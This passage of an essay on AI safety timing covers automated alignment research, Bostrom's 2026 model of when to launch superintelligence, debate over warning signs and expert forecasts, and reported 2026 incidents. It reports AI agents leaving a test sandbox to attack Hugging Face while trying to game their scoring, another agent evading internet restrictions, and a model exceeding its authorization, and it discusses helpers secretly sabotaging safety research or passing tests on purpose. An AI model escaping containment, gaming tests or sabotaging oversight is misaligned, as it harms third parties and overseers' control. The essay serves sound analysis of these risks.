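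This comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods while the humans had to get theirs right the first time. Suppose each attempt has a one in ten chance of producing a very good method. A person with one attempt finds one 10% of the time, and an agent with twenty attempts finds one 88% of the time, even if its ideas are no better. The study is therefore weak evidence that the agents have better ideas than human experts. It is still good evidence that they can do this kind of job, because cheap repeated attempts are a large part of what a developer gains by using AI. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start with did not improve their results, and Chen and colleagues infer that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

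The choice of failures matters more than the unequal contest. The paper's other title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is more accurate. Bostrom mainly feared a system that behaves well in tests because it is too weak to do anything else. Such a system would score well, so agents working to raise the score would have nothing to fix. Chen and colleagues themselves write that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress toward aligned AI.

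The agents also relied on earlier human work. Somebody had to notice that models flatter their users, define the fault and build a test for it before an agent could raise the score.

### Checking the helper

An AI system that does safety research already has to be safe enough for that job. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan in which each AI agent helps people align the next, more capable one. The first agent might secretly sabotage the research after its makers wrongly judge it safe. Or the agents and people might find no solution, but they would at least know that they had failed.

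The paper focuses on a third danger, which remains even if every agent is honest. Much alignment research is fuzzy, meaning that it has no clear test of success, and people find such work hard to supervise. The agents could therefore produce convincing research with serious errors that neither they nor the humans notice. The developers would then build the next system wrongly believing that it was safe.

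More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. Three reviewers who each miss a flaw one time in five will all miss it one time in 125 if their errors are independent, but one time in five if they share the same blind spot. Copies of a single AI system probably share many blind spots.

Leike has argued that judging research is easier than producing it, so people could check an AI helper's work even if they would not have had its ideas themselves. A helper at about human level would also be less able than a superintelligence to fool everyone who examined its work, and it needs to be trustworthy only in a narrow job under supervision. In the August study, nobody had to trust Claude's intentions, because the unseen benchmarks showed whether its methods worked.

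This answer is good where researchers can score the results. It is much weaker where they can't, as with the most important decision, whether the case for a new system's safety is sound. A plan to do the work late therefore works better if people spend the years beforehand turning as much of the problem as possible into things they can measure.

AI systems that help with safety work could also speed up work on making AI more capable. The period in which they are good enough to help but not yet dangerous might then be short, unless developers deliberately extend it by waiting to build more capable systems.

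### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighed the risk of launching a superintelligence against the harm of waiting. He took the person-affecting view, which counts only existing people. He left the impersonal view for later. On that view, extinction is far worse because it prevents all future generations from living. He also set aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

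Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, while some opponents compare it to Russian roulette. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging.

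In his simplest model, people can launch a superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he assumes, people of every age would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, about 0.07% a year, and would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, the expected number of remaining years is (1 − x) × 1,400. That is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. The general rule is:

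launching now raises life expectancy if risk < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly chance of death without superintelligence and m1 the yearly chance after a successful launch, so they are 1/40 and 1/1,400 in the example. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it, and if the two differ, the rule is about life expectancy adjusted for quality. The highest risk that passes the test depends heavily on how much longer people would live:

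| Remaining years after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

A reader objected to the 97% figure because the rule behind it treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Almost anyone would reject the second option, and the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because it will probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that the figure only shows where life expectancy breaks even, not what level of risk is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that some people care about unequal outcomes. The last two points are fair, but they are also reasons not to settle the question by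 average life expectancy.

### How long to wait

A choice between now and never leaves out safety work. In Bostrom's next model, that work lowers the risk steadily while people wait, and some of them die waiting. For an average person alive today:

expected years = years lived before launch + chance of living until launch × (1 − risk at launch) × 1,400

If the risk falls at a continuous rate k, the best moment to launch is when:

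risk = (m0 − m1) / (k + m0)

If the starting risk is 50% and k is 0.1, the risk falls by about 10% a year, so the first year of waiting lowers it by about five percentage points. Each point is worth 14 years of life, so the gain is about 70 years, plus the year itself. The expected loss is 17.5 years, because people have a one in forty chance of dying before the launch and missing an expected 700 years. The gain is larger, so waiting is better at first. As the risk falls, each year of safety work removes less of it, and dying before the launch means missing more expected years of life. The gain and the loss are equal, at about 28 years each, when the risk has fallen to 19.4%, which takes about nine and a half years.

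| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance of living until launch | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 9.5 | 19% | 79% | 899 |
| 20 | 7% | 61% | 807 |
| 40 | 1% | 37% | 536 |

The best wait before launching superintelligence is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. Bostrom finds that, with a starting risk of 50%, people should wait 9.4 years if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year and 1.7 years if it removes 90%. If it removes just 1% a year, they should launch immediately, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to justify the delay.

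These results exaggerate the harm of waiting because the model assumes that people die at a constant rate. At the model's rate of one in forty a year, 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years. At the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day, the figure is about 620 million people, or less than 8%, because much of the world's population is young and most of their deaths are far off. If the formula instead uses a death rate of 1% a year, which is closer to the real one for the next few decades, the best wait in the example rises from nine and a half years to about eighteen, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 8%.

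Bostrom points out that no single date suits everyone. People who are old or seriously ill may not live through even a short delay, so they should want an earlier launch than young and healthy people. Giving extra weight to the worst off would also favor an earlier date.

He then adds further assumptions to the model and concludes that they don't overturn the basic result. That is true when safety work goes quickly but false when it goes slowly, as the best waits for a starting risk of 50% show:

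| Assumptions | Safety work removes 10% of the risk a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| Also, extra years matter less to people who have many | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The 3% discount has such a large effect because it greatly reduces the value of a successful launch. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, while an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The risk at which launching now and never launching are equally good therefore falls from 97% to 44%. For someone who faces a 50% risk and expects no progress on safety, the best choice changes from launching at once in the basic model to never launching.

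### The first months with a finished system

The model so far allows a superintelligence to be launched at any time, but nobody can launch one yet. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is then a deliberate pause before launch.

Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, when researchers could examine the real system, run it under tight restrictions and use its abilities to help with their work. Progress would then slow because the easiest discoveries would come first. In his scenarios, safety work removes risk at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and at 25% a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years and to 2% after that. The first two stages remove nearly half of the risk present at the start of Phase 2 in under sixteen months. At 10% a year, Phase 1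 research would need about six years to do the same.

These rates are assumptions, but they help quantify the case for working late. The table below gives the best pause length in the scenarios where Phase 1 work removes 10% of the risk a year. The starting risk is the risk of launching today, before any of that work.

| Length of Phase 1 | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
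|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 10 years | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before they deploy it fully.

The first half of the advice is harder to defend than the second. Suppose AGI is ten years away and the starting risk is 50%. If people let Phase 1 run its course and then pause for a year, they launch in year 11 with a risk of about 10%. If they could have AGI immediately, the best plan in the model would be to take it, pause for 4.1 years and launch with a risk of about 19%. In the model, the second plan is better because it launches about seven years sooner, even though it nearly doubles the risk of extinction.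 That result depends on how much harm waiting does, which the constant death rate exaggerates.

In another version, Bostrom lets developers test the system during the pause and launch sooner if it passes or later if it fails. A system's chance of failing each test equals its risk. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 years to three and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Developers benefit in both scenarios because they can stop waiting when further delay would do more harm than good.

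The version of the 2026 model with tests assumes that the most dangerous systems are the most likely to fail them. That conflicts with Bostrom's 2014 warning that a dangerous system might behave well in trials. If such systems could pass on purpose, testing would lead developers to launch some of the worst ones early.

Pauses can also do harm, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways. If one comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Development could move to less careful companies or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI could advance suddenly once the pause ends.

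### What the critics say

Häggström had defended Bostrom's reasoning about deadlines in 2014, but he was appalled by the new paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that Bostrom was only working out what the person-affecting view implies.

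In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper this way. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. He also wrote that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, and that philosophers can usefully study the parts separately. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means readers shouldn't treat the paper's dates as his advice on what to do.

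Häggström and Kulveit both think the paper leaves out most of what living people want. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Kulveit mentions people who want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, or want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that concern for one's children favours a later launch, but replied that concern for aging parents favours an earlier one. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had postponed.

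His last answer is unconvincing. A person-affecting view that counts preferences has to include a living person's wish that humanity outlast her. It is unclear how much including such wishes would change the dates. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom has not answered him directly, but he told Kulveit that a patient can decide about surgery and still want somebody to work out the odds first. The comparison supports Häggström's point, because a patient risks only his own life, while whoever launches a superintelligence risks everybody's.

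The harshest comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* came from a user called habryka, who compared the person-affecting view to a willingness to kill others in order to survive, which he called "deeply sociopathic." He argued that, by the paper's reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's future for a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on amenities for present citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, so their priorities are closer to the person-affecting view than to one that counts all possible people equally. Habryka answered that a government can care less about future people without being indifferent to extinction. He is right, and this is the main reason not to use the paper as a guide for governments.

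Another commenter pointed out that the model allows only two outcomes for people who live to see the launch, death or a very long and pleasant life. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is a real possibility, a successful launch is worth less than Bostrom assumes, and people should accept less risk to achieve one.

The same formula gives very different launch times under different moral views. On the impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and drops to almost nothing after a successful launch. If the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by about 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about 39 years, when the risk reaches 1%. The person-affecting calculation gave a wait of nine and a half years and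 a risk of 19%.

### Whether Bostrom changed his mind

The 2026 paper is consistent with the 2014 remark. Bostrom never claims that humanity is now ready for superintelligence, and many of his examples assume that launching one today would probably kill everyone. He asks when people should launch one even though they aren't ready, and he considers only the interests of people alive now. The book had already noted that considering only their interests favours speed.

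Bostrom has changed one of the assumptions behind the argument for starting early. In 2014 he thought developers would need to solve the safety problem before the first superintelligence existed. In his 2026 paper he assumes they can keep a finished system under control for months or years while they study it. If so, they can do more of the safety work late. He offers no evidence in the paper that such control is possible, and a fast takeoff could rule it out.

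Even on this assumption, early safety work keeps much of its value, because the model multiplies all the reductions in risk. Work that removes a third of the risk before AGI arrives also removes a third of whatever is left after the windfall, provided the pause stays the same length. With a starting risk of 50%, ten years of such work shorten the best pause from 4.1 years to one year and still roughly halve the risk at launch. But the model assumes that the reductions multiply. If researchers with a finished system would rediscover everything useful their predecessors had found, the early work would add nothing.

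Where early safety work remains useful for later systems, the person-affecting view, which counts only people alive now, supports it more strongly than it supports delaying AGI. At the current death rate, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay, whereas research done before AGI exists can improve safety without delaying AGI.

The pause needs preparation too. If developers take three months to build their tests and agree on who may order a launch, they add three months to the wait, and about 15 million people die of ordinary causes in that time. Developers also need enough time for the pause itself. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is for the leading developer to give up part of its lead, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the present lead at a few months, and the best pause in many of his scenarios is over a year.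 To pause for longer than its lead, the leader would need an agreement with its competitors, and by Bostrom's 2014 argument, that agreement is easier to reach before anyone knows who will be ahead.

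## How much warning came, and whether it was acted on

Anyone who plans to do most of the safety work late has to notice when AGI is close and then act. Hanson expected concrete signs of trouble early enough to respond, while Bostrom thought AI might give hardly any warning before takeoff. Even if there are signs, people might see them and do nothing.

### Waiting for an alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Only three of eight groups of three students reacted, and the others stayed even when the smoke made them cough. If each student in a group had reacted with the same 75% probability, independently of the others, at least one student would have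 reacted in about 98% of groups. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares later ran, thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. Each tried to seem calm while glancing at the others, who were doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, because most alarms are false, but it lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky argues that people who want to postpone safety work until AGI is nearer are waiting for an alarm of this kind, and that there won't be one.

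Yudkowsky's reasons are mostly that people are bad at judging how far off a technology is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he did it himself. People outside the leading project are in a worse position, because the date depends on what the best-informed team knows, and they know less. Researchers also judge by how hard their work is with today's tools, which improve. When Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes before one graduate student can do in a week what the whole field of neural networks could once barely do, the most common answer was five years.

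He also doubts that confident forecasts are based on any model of progress. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named the Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which programs then scored 50% to 60%. That researcher was confident that programs would not reach 80% or 90%. Within months, a program scored about 70%.

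Leading researchers had written that they would be convinced AGI was near if they could see how to build it, stopped finding their own work difficult, or were impressed by how intelligently a machine converses. Yudkowsky thinks all this will happen only when AGI more or less exists, and that people will argue about any earlier sign. When the program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learned that a computer can play chess without being intelligent in other ways. Conversation has since proved just as open to argument. A later commenter on the essay wrote that ChatGPT seemed smart to talk to, and asked whether that made it AGI.

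Another commenter used a die to explain why a forecast can stay the same until just before the event. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 expects to need twenty rolls, and still expects to need twenty more just before the last one. If the missing breakthroughs arrive at random like this, "decades away" will sound as reasonable the year before AGI as it did thirty years earlier.

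Yudkowsky's last argument is that incompetent institutions stay incompetent, which he calls the law of continued failure. He says a country that protects bank accounts with a nine-digit number will not suddenly become good at security after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. He likewise expects institutions that ignored the early signs of AGI to mishandle the later ones.

### Acting without an alarm

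Katja Grace, lead author of a survey that Yudkowsky cites, agrees with about half of his essay but thinks he is wrong about fire alarms. Grace (2021) points out that they don't reliably get people out of buildings. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and quickly obeyed someone in a vest. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had wanted to finish their meals. She suspects alarms mostly help by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, and letting authorities order everyone out.

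She thinks people usually respond to danger more gradually. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs, and a third goes to look. Embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it. Small groups of scientists worried about the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976 and countries began to ban the chemicals responsible. A few biologists worried about recombinant DNA experiments, and their concern led to the Asilomar conference, although other scientists opposed them until the end.

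Grace admits that she looked these cases up quickly. They show that people can act on a disputed danger, but they give less reason to expect that people will act fast enough. Damage to the ozone layer builds up over decades, so a slow response could still prevent most of it, but a takeoff that lasts months might be over before a slow response had any effect.

A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the forum version of Grace's essay, accepted that most dangers have no alarm but thought this supported Yudkowsky, because without an alarm people have no way to agree on when to act. Grace's best answer is that people build alarms. Long before any fire, somebody decides how much smoke should set one off and what everyone must then do, and nobody considers that person a coward. AI developers could likewise choose their own triggers in advance instead of waiting for a sign so clear that everyone agrees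 on it.

### What the forecasters expected

Yudkowsky predicted that the arrival of AGI would be about as hard to forecast after each breakthrough as before it. Surveys of experts are a fair test of this prediction, as long as the answers compared are to the same question.

| When asked | What AI must be able to do | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | about 27 |
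| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | Same | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | Same | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | Same | 2042 | 18 |
| December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2098 | 74 |

The first row comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the survey behind the dates in Bostrom's book. The survey went to about 550 people and got 170 replies. The 72 respondents who had attended AGI conferences gave a median date of 2040, and the 29 from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. The most-cited researchers also expected a slower takeoff, with a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 50% chance within thirty, compared with 10% and 75% for all respondents. The experts with the best technical credentials were therefore further from Bostrom's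 view than the combined figures suggest.

Respondents also didn't know which signs to watch for. When asked which research approaches would contribute most, with several answers allowed, 48% chose cognitive science, 40% neural networks and 36% large datasets. About a third chose methods not yet invented. Today's language models are neural networks trained on very large datasets.

The remaining rows come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used a stricter definition, partly because the group feared that respondents to earlier surveys had pictured a fairly modest machine. The new definition may explain much of the jump from 2040 to 2061. The later figures are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results published in September 2026. The median date moved nineteen years earlier in eight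 years, and most of the shift came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made language models famous.

For a while, the forecasts had been getting later. *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019 and found that their predicted date had moved from 2062 to 2076. OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. Researchers became more relaxed just as the technology that would later alarm them appeared, which is what Yudkowsky would have predicted. The sharp change after 2022 fits Grace's account better, because a visible advance changed many minds without producing agreement.

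The last two rows of the table can't both be right. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first, let alone 56 years later. The gap was wider in 2016, when the estimates were 44 years for tasks and 121 for occupations. AI Impacts asks different people the two questions, so no individual has to contradict himself. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the order of the questions causes the gap. Before people date the automation of all occupations, they give dates for several particular ones, including one they expect to be among the last, and they may then feel they have to pick a still later date for all of them.

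Answers to the same question can also depend on its wording. In its glossary, AI Impacts distinguishes asking for the year in which a milestone becomes 50% likely from asking how likely it is by a given year. For these reasons, the dates are weak evidence. Changes over time in answers to the same question are better evidence, but AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the latest answers, which it collected in December 2024. Only about 10% of the people it invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to.

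Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from that spring, gives later dates still. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The institute asks when most of its panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert puts an 80% chance on this happening before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, say 2047. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and even odds only in the late 2050s.

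The panel has a poor record on shorter-term questions. It forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, one model had reached three hours and six minutes. In an earlier round, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a model had already scored 33% on one set of the test's problems when the institute published the forecasts. People who underestimate progress over the next few months may also predict AGI too late, but a programming test is weak evidence about most of the occupations in the definition.

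The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, expects much earlier dates but has changed its mind more often. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described an intelligence explosion beginning in 2027. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November the whole group concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. By this they mean a system that a company would rather depend on alone than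 on the best human researchers working without AI.

Someone who waited for the forecasters to agree would have worried less in January and become alarmed in November. Researchers also disagreed about whether AGI already existed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 22% thought it did and 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental discovery. Yudkowsky has been right on this point so far.

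### What the measurements settle

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress directly by giving models software tasks and recording how long skilled people need for the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, a doubling roughly every five months. By May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of 16 hours or more, though METR warned that its own tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

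These figures count against Bostrom's idea of one last missing component, because AI systems improved steadily over three years, in public view. But takeoff begins at human level, so a gradual approach to that level doesn't show that the next stage will be gradual too.

Forecasts based on time horizons are also sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. The horizon at 80% reliability was about three hours in the spring of 2026. If it doubles every four months, it will reach a working month of 167 hours in just under two years. If it doubles every five and a half months, as Kokotajlo's group had assumed earlier, it will take more than two and a half years. Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI system needs before it can replace a company's programmers. In April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. That change alone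 brings the forecast date about six months closer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that perhaps no finite horizon is the right threshold. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up the engineers who use it.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. This was their reason for returning to a forecast of 2027.

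The writer Ramez Naam drew the opposite conclusion that month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to score the answers. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on what AI does inside those companies. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied.

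METR looked at Anthropic's overall pace, while Naam looked at individual tasks at other companies, so both could be right. AI can double the pace of research while failing at long, messy projects, if people do the parts it can't and use it for the rest. That would not be an intelligence explosion, because people would limit the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, took a position between the two. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warned against both ignoring 2027 and planning only for it. He also complained that people had waited for three METR staff to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months.

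The evidence shows that AI now speeds up AI research to some extent, but not how far this will go. Even without an intelligence explosion, doubling the pace of progress would halve the warning time, because two years of progress at the old rate would take only one.

### The break-ins of 2026

Forecasts and benchmarks give warning of when AGI might arrive. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes these from "warning shots," events that show AI to be dangerous, such as a system trying to break out of a laboratory.

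In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the groups found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test scored them so that they could outwit it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu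 Agency.

Brooks had expected badly behaved machines to come long before dangerous ones, and these incidents support his view. The agents' faults were visible, unlike the ones Bostrom feared, but visible failures can't rule out hidden ones. The dates are less reassuring, because a developer that needs a week to discover that hundreds of its agents have attacked another company can't count on noticing something subtler in time.

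OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic described halting outside cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September.

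Five days later, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that others backed him, including Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. He committed Anthropic to the first of these. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers should slow down.

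Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was not enough. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, because any of them could simply stop. There is some support for his view, since OpenAI had just stopped part of its training for two weeks that summer without waiting for anyone. But a company loses little in two weeks, and Bostrom's point about the triggers concerns a developer that stops for good while its rivals continue.

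On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then paused training and most other work with its most capable models, and promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do.

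The US government did not order any of this. President Trump vowed at the end of September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, but he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls the same day.

### What followed

The pause did not last long. By 19 November, less than two months after the news about GPT-6.1, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). According to *2027*, from The Random Archivist's personal blog, OpenAI's own documentation rated the new model's ability to improve AI as "High." The same blog quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in October that his company was starting to get onto the "treadmill" of AI that improves itself.

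Christiano had meanwhile become more worried. In talks and an interview in November, he predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security had improved a lot. Some of September's proposals moved forward. OpenAI let outside evaluators in, though Mowshowitz called them only "somewhat embedded." According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, it also published how quickly its models were improving at predicting text during the first stage of training, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed this as a measure of the pace of progress.

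This measure could become the kind of alarm that Grace says people can build. If the leading developers agreed in advance that a certain rate of improvement would trigger a slowdown, nobody would have to look frightened by proposing one at the time. So far OpenAI has proposed only the measure. Somebody still has to decide what rate is too fast and which developers would have to slow down.

### Whether the warnings worked

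Grace's account explains much of what happened in 2026. A few people spoke up early, evidence accumulated, and opinion shifted. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a later survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Two heads of major laboratories publicly agreed to slow down, although Yudkowsky had expected such leaders to keep ridiculing these worries until the end.

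He did better on the law of continued failure. OpenAI's agents escaped in July, the company tightened its controls, and another agent got out in September. OpenAI paused because its agents had escaped, and tied the restart to better safeguards. That is a sensible response to a security fault, but it doesn't show whether anyone is ready for the much more capable systems that the training is meant to produce, which was Bostrom's broader question. The longest pause in 2026 lasted weeks, while the best pause in many of the scenarios in Bostrom's 2026 paper lasts more than a year.

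Neither essay explains well why people didn't do more. Yudkowsky and Grace both thought that embarrassment holds people back. It probably did in 2017, but by late 2026 little of that embarrassment was left. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a poll the following September, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). These figures show that a person who worries about AI is no longer alone, although people who tell a pollster they see a risk may not accept slower progress to reduce it. Competition better explains why the companies didn't do more. An executive can believe the warnings, say so in public, and still release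 the next model because a rival will release one too.

How much notice people got depends on when the dangerous system arrives. If it arrives in 2027, they had about four years' notice from the shift in the 2023 survey and about one from the attack on Hugging Face. If it arrives in 2038, Ord's median, they had 15 and 12 years. If it arrives in 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's date, they had 27 and 24. A 25-year safety programme that began with the 2023 survey would finish in 2048, in time only for the 2050 date. One that began in 2014, when Bostrom's book appeared, would finish in 2039, a year too late for Ord's date. A five-year programme that began at either warning would finish too late only if the system arrived in 2027. To be ready by then, it would have had to start by 2022.

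## What the early safety work produced

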